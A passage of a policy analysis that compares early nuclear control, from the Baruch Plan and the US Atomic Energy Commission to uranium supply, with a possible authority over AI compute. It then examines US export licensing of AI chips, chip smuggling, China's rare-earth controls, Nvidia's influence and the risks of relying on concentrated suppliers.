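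Barnard and colleagues therefore divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An activity was dangerous if it gave a bomb-maker the raw material, turned that material into enough plutonium or uranium-235 for a bomb, or made the weapon. Under their proposal, an international Atomic Development Authority would have the sole right to carry out dangerous activities. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and conduct all research on nuclear explosives.

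Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The authority would own this fuel and lease it to them. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the authority's own plants and half from licensed ones.

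Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, and inspectors would no longer have to judge what the miner planned to do with the ore. The authority's own geologists and engineers would also notice a good deal during their ordinary work, and they would know the technology as well as anyone who tried to evade them.

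All of this depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits of it occurring in few places. Thorium can help to make bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. The consultants claimed only that uranium would remain essential for a decade or two. They also thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952. That device needed a fission bomb to ignite it, so uranium was still essential.

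The authority would have had no real army, and a United Nations guard at its plants would have been "little more than a token". Its main protection would have been to spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. This was a sensible way for a weak body to control something that strong states wanted, but it meant building the makings of a weapons programme in countries that had none.

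### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, kept the division between dangerous and safe activities. Baruch loosened the ownership requirement slightly, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and letting the form of control over mines depend on local conditions. He also warned that the public had overestimated denaturing. He was right about plutonium, since a bomb-maker can use the mixture of isotopes from an ordinary power reactor.

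His main additions concerned punishment. Countries would agree in advance on severe penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing the authority's property, or property it had licensed;
- deliberately interfering with its work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that there would be no time for a long debate. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants, or less if it had prepared secretly.

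The consultants had relied on warning instead. Under their plan, a seizure would alert other countries, which could respond alone or together and could start making their own bombs without a Security Council vote. It isn't clear how much Baruch's clause would have added. Punishing the Soviet Union would probably mean a war between great powers under any voting rule. Some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. But Baruch also had to persuade Americans to give up their best weapon, and he said that no country would do so for words alone.

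The plan would come into force in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The consultants had left this timing open but insisted that the authority begin with raw materials. In practice, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists while the United States still had its bombs.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

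Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would first sign a ban, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reported in July that each government would punish violators within its own borders. The plan would have disarmed the United States, the only country with bombs, before anyone could check what other countries were building.

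Gromyko set out his objections to the American plan in a February 1947 speech, recorded in the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He said that the plan would preserve one country's monopoly, that it postponed the ban indefinitely, and that the United States was using its continued production of bombs to put pressure on others. He argued that removing the veto violated the United Nations Charter and assumed from the start that the great powers would be the ones to cheat.

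Gromyko accepted that an inspection body could take its everyday decisions by majority vote, and Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection the previous November, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The two sides were further apart on ownership. Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet diplomat, said that international ownership denied the sovereignty of states and that the authority "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries", according to a summary of his case in a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. He also had strategic objections.

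Vyshinsky's economic argument deserves more attention, because an authority that ran half the world's nuclear power stations could decide which countries got electricity from them. The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in such a body. When the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan at the end of December 1946, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

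Much of the public argument was about the veto, but a different plan would probably have failed too, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to be without the bomb while the other might have it. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Wilson Center account concludes that the careful Soviet diplomacy of late 1946 does not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even wanted one. According to OSTI, a US Department of Energy office, the United States was sending its soldiers home and would not surrender the bomb without strong controls while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe.

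### Government ownership in the United States

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian agency, and Lilienthal became its first chairman. The Act gave the commission title to all fissionable material in the United States, present and future, and made it the sole owner of plants that could produce such material in significant quantities. Anyone who already owned fissionable material would receive compensation. Inventors could not patent devices useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. The Act also restricted nuclear information, and a court could impose the death penalty on someone who passed it on in order to harm the United States.

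Uranium ore was an exception to government ownership. Private companies could keep mining it, but they needed a licence to sell or move it, and the commission was nearly the only buyer.

Congress chose ownership because the government had already paid about $2 billion for the wartime project, most of the knowledge was secret, and few members wanted a private company to possess bomb material. James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers who had worked on the bill, wrote in *The Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) that it created "an island of socialism in the midst of a free enterprise economy".

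Congress loosened the system in 1954 and again in 1964:

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissionable material | Commission owns all of it | Commission owns it and leases it to licensed users | Licensed companies may own it |
| Power reactors | Commission only | Companies may own them under licence | No change |
| Uranium enrichment | Commission's plants | Commission's plants in practice | Commission enriches customers' own uranium for a fee from 1969 |
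| Nuclear weapons | Government only | Government only | Government only |

Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 largely because secrecy had failed. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs by then, so keeping American companies out of the industry no longer protected much. President Eisenhower had promised in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and American officials worried that the Soviet Union or Britain would sell reactors abroad first. Companies wanted to build power stations, and Congress wanted them to pay for it. The new Act let companies own reactors, relaxed the rules on patents and allowed more cooperation with allies.

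Money was the main reason for the 1964 change. Under the leasing system, the government had to pay up front for the fuel in every private reactor and collect rent later. This was manageable while reactors were few and small, but utilities had begun to order large ones. The commission also had more enriched uranium and plutonium than it needed, and President Johnson cut production of both in January 1964. The 1964 Act allowed private ownership immediately and required the owners of power reactors to buy their leased fuel by mid-1973.

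The commission kept the power to license after it gave up ownership. It's hard to show that government ownership by itself had made the material much more secure. In 1965 the commission found that a fuel company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. The company had been processing government-owned uranium since the late 1950s, but the commission had lacked a good record of where that uranium was. Investigators never established whether someone had stolen the missing material or the plant had lost it in pipes, floors and waste.

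### Who supplied the ore and ran the plants

The commission owned its material by law, but at first it depended on the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The mine had by far the richest uranium ore then known and supplied roughly two-thirds of the uranium for the wartime project. It belonged to Union Minière, a Belgian company, and the Congolese miners had no part in the negotiations over its ore. In 1944 the Belgian government gave the United States and Britain first claim on the ore for ten years, in return for a promise that Belgium would share in any commercial use of nuclear energy. Belgium later pressed for more definite terms, and in 1951 the United States and Britain agreed to pay extra to finance Belgian nuclear research.

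Buying ore jointly also gave Britain leverage. The two governments agreed in 1946 to divide the ore equally, although Britain did not yet have a plant that could use its half. The Atomic Energy Act then cut Britain off from American nuclear information, even though British scientists had worked on the wartime project. By late 1947, American officials expected their own plants to run short of uranium. Under an agreement of January 1948, the United States received all the Congo's production for that year and the next, and Britain regained a limited exchange of information. Britain also gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb.

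The commission then found other suppliers, which is a way to reduce dependence under Emerson's theory. From 1948 it guaranteed high prices for uranium from American mines, and it also signed contracts with South African and Canadian producers. In about twelve years, the American programme went from depending on one foreign mine to having a domestic surplus. By 1960, American mills were producing more than 17,000 tons of uranium concentrate a year, and the commission was trying to slow its purchases. Shinkolobwe closed that year, around the time of Congolese independence, with little effect on the programme.

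The commission also depended on companies to run its plants. When it took over from the army in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government workers and almost 38,000 employees of contractors, according to Alice Buck's *The History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983). DuPont, the most important contractor, had already left on 1 September 1946. It had built and run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs and a fee of one dollar. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and its executives did not want to stay in the weapons business.

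General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford and, as part of the deal, received a government-funded nuclear laboratory near its headquarters in New York State. The reactors kept running because most of the workers stayed and changed employer. Monsanto gave up the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee at the end of 1947, and Union Carbide took over. In 1950, when the government wanted a second plutonium site, Truman asked DuPont to return. The company agreed, again for one dollar, and ran the Savannah River plant in South Carolina until 1989.

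These contractors could leave, but production continued when they did, because the government owned the buildings and machines, several large companies had the necessary skills, and no two contractors left together. The loss of individual experts did more damage. Many scientists and technicians went home from Los Alamos after the war, and in April 1947 the commissioners told Truman that the country had no assembled bomb ready for use. It had parts for a small number of bombs but few people trained to assemble them, so for a while it could not have used its nuclear monopoly quickly.

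The nuclear industry may also have captured the commission. The 1954 Act made the commission responsible both for promoting nuclear power and for licensing reactors. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of playing down safety problems to protect the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. But the commissioners had wanted nuclear power to succeed before there was any private industry to influence them. An authority with a duty to promote a technology may therefore favor it even with little pressure from industry.

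### The Soviet and British tests

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Earlier estimates of how long the American monopoly would last varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised American wartime science, predicted in 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Barnard and colleagues expected the position to change profoundly in five to twenty years.

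General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, relied on control of the uranium supply. He reported in December 1945 that the joint American and British purchasing body controlled about 97% of production in the countries then mining uranium, and he thought a Soviet bomb might take as long as twenty years. He had counted only existing mines. The Soviet Union took uranium from Germany at the end of the war and opened or expanded mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, using poorer ores and extensive forced labour. Spies had also passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, which saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium.

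Britain had been a partner in the wartime project. In January 1947, five months after Congress cut it off from the American programme through the Atomic Energy Act, its government decided to build its own bomb, which it first tested on 3 October 1952. British ministers also had other reasons for wanting a bomb, including national standing, so the Act was probably not the deciding cause. But it removed any chance that Britain would settle for a share in the American programme.

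These tests were breakouts from the American monopoly, but neither violated American law. The commission owned all fissionable material in the United States but had no rights over any in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union built its test site. The international authority would have had such rights, so the failure to create it in 1946 mattered a great deal. A national compute authority would likewise have no rights over compute in other countries.

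### Comparing chips with uranium

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium. The four properties they find in compute also describe nuclear material in 1946 fairly well. Uranium came from a few mines, and separation plants were enormous and used a great deal of electricity. In both cases, the physical input is easier to control than the knowledge. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, much as the consultants left research reactors to universities. They also recommend regularly reviewing which technologies to control, and the consultants too expected the line between dangerous and safe to move.

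Some weaknesses of nuclear control also apply to compute. The consultants thought separation plants would probably always be huge and power-hungry, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later did the same work with a small fraction of the electricity, in buildings that are much easier to hide. Better algorithms and chips could have a similar effect on AI training, and Sastry and colleagues list both as limits on what control of compute can achieve. The compute needed for a given AI capability also tends to fall, so a threshold that rules out a dangerous model today may allow it in a few years. Nuclear controls largely avoid this problem because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, about six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb, depends on physics and changes little from year to year.

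For inspection, the most important difference between uranium and compute is civilian use. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so a ban on private production would have interrupted very little. The American government had also paid for nearly all the plants that its commission came to own. AI chips are already mostly in private hands and in commercial use. The consultants' best idea was to outlaw a whole activity so that inspectors need not judge its purpose. To apply that idea to compute, a government would have to outlaw private ownership of large clusters, including those that run ordinary commercial services. If it left them in private hands, it would have to detect unlawful activity inside lawful facilities, a task the consultants thought nearly hopeless.

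Licensing the use of denatured fuel was meant to allow civilian industry without giving it the means to make a bomb. The nearest equivalent for compute might be chips with a physical limit on how many can work together, which Sastry and colleagues discuss. The comparison is looser because a customer may need well-connected chips for an ordinary purpose, such as running a large model.

Chips also lose value much sooner than nuclear material does, because faster ones keep arriving. Half of a quantity of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer, so a government can build a stockpile and stop buying. At the current rate of growth, an authority that stopped buying chips would soon hold only a small share of the world's compute. Obsolescence helps an authority against smugglers, whose chips lose their importance unless they keep getting new ones. But it also means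 the authority can't become independent of its suppliers the way the commission did. In 1964 the United States could cut production of bomb material and remain just as well armed. To stop buying chips without losing its share of compute, an authority would need everyone else to stop as well.

The last difference is that each new bomb needs more plutonium, whereas a trained model is a file that can be copied with almost none of the compute used to train it. By guarding its plutonium, the commission could be sure that nobody else would make a bomb from that stock, but a compute authority could keep all its chips and still lose control of the models trained on them. The Soviet Union stole a bomb design and still needed four years of industrial work to build a bomb. Someone who stole a trained model could start using it as soon as they had enough chips to run it, which could be far fewer than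 the number that trained it.

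## US export licences for AI chips and the suppliers behind them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, already uses a licensing system to decide which foreign buyers may have the most powerful AI chips. Since November 2026 it has also restricted who may rent them abroad. American companies can buy chips and train models on them without its permission, so it acts as a compute authority only for other countries.

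Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. The bureau regulates them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these, and a chip stays under the rule after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau's authority over foreign factories therefore depends on American firms continuing to supply things that those factories can't easily replace.

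### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first rule covered chips that had both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections. A year later the bureau stopped using connection speed as a test and relied on processing power, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's processing power but more memory, so it is poor for training but quite good for running trained models. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

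The bureau scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bits in each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

The Biden administration went much further in its last week, in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions have large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Eighteen close allies faced few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, remained almost entirely shut out. Each of the roughly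 120 other countries could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The cap would still have allowed a large training run, since that many chips could finish one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

Data-centre operators could exceed the cap if the bureau approved them. An approved company from the United States or a close ally could put up to 7% of its capacity in any one of the middle countries, and an approved company from elsewhere could acquire about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Approved companies had to meet security and reporting rules. The framework also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models.

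Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Industry and allied governments had protested against the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau didn't formally remove it until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to take account of rules that were still law.

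Policy on sales to China changed direction even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped the sales. In July the government said it would grant licences. Nvidia then agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power.

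### What an H200 licence requires

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned Trump's decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its officials had previously presumed that they would refuse applications. Under the rule, they would judge each application separately if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and was already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip meet these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips do not.

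The seller has to do a good deal to qualify:

- It must show that the exports won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Its total exports of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- It must confirm that no military, military-intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or use them remotely.
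- It must describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list any remote users from China and six other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory can't have a financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample that it has chosen itself, and the bureau can disqualify the laboratory at any time for any reason. Testing can show how powerful a chip is, but not who will use it or for what. The bureau relies for that information mainly on statements from the seller, who gets much of it from the buyer. The rule also bars a cloud company with licensed chips from passing on models trained on them to anyone it hasn't disclosed, unless the bureau agrees. American officials would probably struggle to check this inside a Chinese data centre.

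Only exports from the United States get the easier review. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they do, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The government probably taxes the chips as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

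The US government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but China's government then withheld permission for large imports. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, slightly fewer than the number of chips that smugglers had brought into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason.

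### Renting chips in another country

Controls on sales did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The bureau had advised that a company that only provides computing capacity isn't exporting anything, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one,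 because otherwise a customer could stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of forty places and training on all of them together.

Data centres have to find out who owns their customers. If a customer refuses to say, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies to chips that data centres already have. A data centre that starts renting to a Chinese company years after buying its chips needs a licence, and those already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese shopping site could still rent chips for that purpose.

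Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks buyers are more likely to divert chips. US-headquartered companies can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the exporter reports each transaction monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also mentions a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which other law firms' summaries leave out.

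The bureau may not have had the power to do this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It is also unclear who decides policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided. Commerce kept the legal authority, but other parts of the government had decided how to use it.

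### Penalties and smuggling

A company that exports controlled chips without a licence can lose the right to export. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation can also bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction without proving intent. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to Huawei without licences.

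American courts can't easily reach a data-centre operator in another country, but the bureau can put the company on its Entity List, after which other firms need a licence to supply it. Under the November 2026 rule, the US could also impose temporary export bans, and import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. For an operator that wants each new generation of chips, losing future supplies could be worse than a fine. This penalty works only while American-controlled chips are clearly better than anything else the operator could buy.

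Estimates of chip smuggling to China vary widely. In a 2025 paper for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is not directly comparable because it covers a longer period and converts chips to H100-equivalents. If that median is right, and so is ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies have 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, nearly a quarter of those companies' compute is smuggled.

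Prosecutors have found much less smuggling than Epoch AI estimates. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. On the same day, Trump announced that Chinese companies would be able to buy the H200 legally.

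A licensing authority also has to be willing to pursue its own industry's customers. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, over possible smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on a Singapore chip investigation involving Nvidia to find out whether officials mishandled it, though nobody has yet established that they did.

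### How many firms there are at each stage

American licences are powerful because so few firms can make what an AI cluster needs. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages of the supply chain using a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the producers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized producers that would produce the same score. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800.

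| Stage | Main producers | Index | Equal-sized producers with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by use | About a dozen developers | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, with AMD, Google and others well behind | At least 6,900 | At most 1.5 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | At least 8,100 | At most 1.2 |
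| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | 10,000 | 1 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | China | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | China | About 9,800 | 1 |

The figures for design and fabrication are minimums based on Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip sales and TSMC's share of about 90% of the most advanced chips. The rows for minerals count countries instead of firms. China has many refiners, but they all need the Chinese government's permission to export controlled minerals, so it can make them act as one supplier.

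Akimitsu found that the public and regulators pay most attention to the least concentrated stages of the supply chain, models and cloud computing. The most concentrated stages are usually abroad or under state control, where American competition law can't reach them. He also found that mineral reserves are much more widely spread than refining. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of aluminium ore and has no deposits of its own. More countries could therefore build refineries, though it would take time and money.

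He argues that the danger of concentrated supply is losing the input, because a higher price would barely matter. If a $30,000 chip contains $3 worth of some mineral and the mineral's price rises tenfold, the chip costs $27 more, an increase of less than 0.1%. Without the mineral, the chip can't be made at all. The index doesn't measure how much a particular buyer needs the input. AI chips are mostly silicon, and gallium matters more for power electronics and radar, so a score near 10,000 doesn't mean that losing Chinese gallium would stop AI chip production.

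*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide. Many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, takes this as a reason to think governments could control AI hardware more easily than nuclear equipment. That seems right for keeping chips from outsiders. A country that wants a controlled vacuum pump can approach dozens of makers and hope one is careless, but a country that wants the most advanced lithography machine has to persuade ASML and the Dutch government. But the small number of makers is a weakness for an authority that needs chips itself, because by Emerson's rule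 a supplier gains power when its customer cannot buy elsewhere. No single supplier could hold up all the nuclear exporters. The US government relied on a few firms and allied governments to make its chip controls work, and American industry similarly relied on China for minerals it needed.

### China's rare-earth controls

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for the new American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements to any country. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, are used in the heat-resistant magnets in electric cars and missiles. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths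 in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

Carmakers were short of magnets within weeks, and Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago. The US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restriction in July, after the two countries reached an understanding on rare earths. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that month that permission to sell the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets. His statement is the clearest evidence that a foreign supplier changed an American decision about chip licences. The shortage in the car industry gave the US government reason enough to compromise, so China didn't need to threaten the supply of AI chips.

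In October 2025 China added five elements to its rare-earth export controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) observes that the United States has long controlled chips in the same way. China also said it would review sales of rare earths for use in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month.

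China and the United States had used export licences against each other, and both then suspended some of their restrictions. China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April ones. The United States suspended a recent rule that had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

The one-year suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but on 9 November China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Later that month China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January, although exporters still need licences and can't supply American military users. The US government extended some of its own concessions, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that China had not fully kept the promises it made in Busan.

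The rental rule tested the truce within days. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures but didn't say what they would be, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A week later it announced the longer suspension for gallium and the other minerals. The suspension suggests China was reluctant to cut off supplies over the rule, perhaps because its own exporters would lose sales and their customers would look elsewhere. Short extensions also let it threaten a cut-off every few weeks without suffering the losses from one. At the start of December the two governments were still negotiating, and the United States had announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

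### Nvidia's influence on the rules

Nvidia also wanted looser controls, so it is hard to tell how much of the policy change was due to China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). He lobbied for months before the H200 decision. In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the sales by arguing similarly that they would strengthen the American technology industry.

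Nvidia was powerful in Washington because it had access to the president, and because officials worried about American leadership in AI had reason to listen to the industry's most important supplier. The government's share of the revenue from licensed sales to China probably helped too, since it gave the licensing authority a financial interest in approving them. This kind of influence is closer to capture than to withholding supply. Nvidia didn't have to threaten to withhold chips from American customers, and carrying out such a threat would have been very expensive. Customers with headquarters in China provided only $7.9 billion of its revenue, or about 8%, in the three months to 26 July 2026. Its licensed sales of the H200's generation to China came to $2.4 billion, or about 2%, in the following quarter.

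This influence had limits. Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, and the Trump administration did not approve the request, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. The November 2026 rule also went against Nvidia's interests. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, though Kress expected no effect because other customers were waiting for the chips.

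Part of the influence also seems to have been personal. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. The Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about the suspicion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Lutnick, who had also pushed for looser sales, came under pressure to leave. The bureau issued the rental rule within days, though it may have been preparing the rule for much longer, so the resignation may not have been the cause. Still, a company that influences policy through a few people can lose much of that influence when they go, whereas China's hold over rare earths doesn't depend on who runs a company.

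### Five suppliers over ten years

Small risks at each supplier can add up to a large risk for a compute authority that depends on all of them. Suppose an authority needs five suppliers, such as a chip designer, a fabricator, a memory maker, a lithography firm and a mineral refiner. If each is 98% likely to keep delivering in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all five deliver for one year is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Over ten years, the chance that all five keep delivering is 0.98⁵⁰ (five suppliers times ten years), or about 36%.

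The result depends heavily on the 98% figure, which is invented. At 99% the probability rises to about 61%, and at 95% it falls to about 8%. The right figure also varies by supplier. For minerals, 98% looks far too high, since China restricted gallium exports in 2023, banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024 and restricted rare earth exports in 2025. It may be too low for a memory maker in South Korea, which has an American security guarantee and would lose its best customers if it refused.

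The suppliers are also not independent, and assuming they are makes some disruption look too likely and a complete stop much too unlikely. A war over Taiwan could stop chip design customers, fabrication and packaging at once, and a trade dispute could lead one government to restrict several inputs. If the five suppliers always acted together, there would be one 2% risk a year instead of five. The chance of ten undisturbed years would then be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the chance of losing all five at once during the decade would be about 18%. If they were independent, the chance of all five refusing in the same year at some point in the decade would be about one in 30 million.

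Refusing would also hurt the supplier. Nvidia would lose most of its revenue if it stopped selling to American customers, and ASML would lose parts and technology that it buys from the United States. Suppliers are therefore likely to refuse only when something very important is at stake, so the yearly risk of refusal will be low in ordinary times and high in a crisis.

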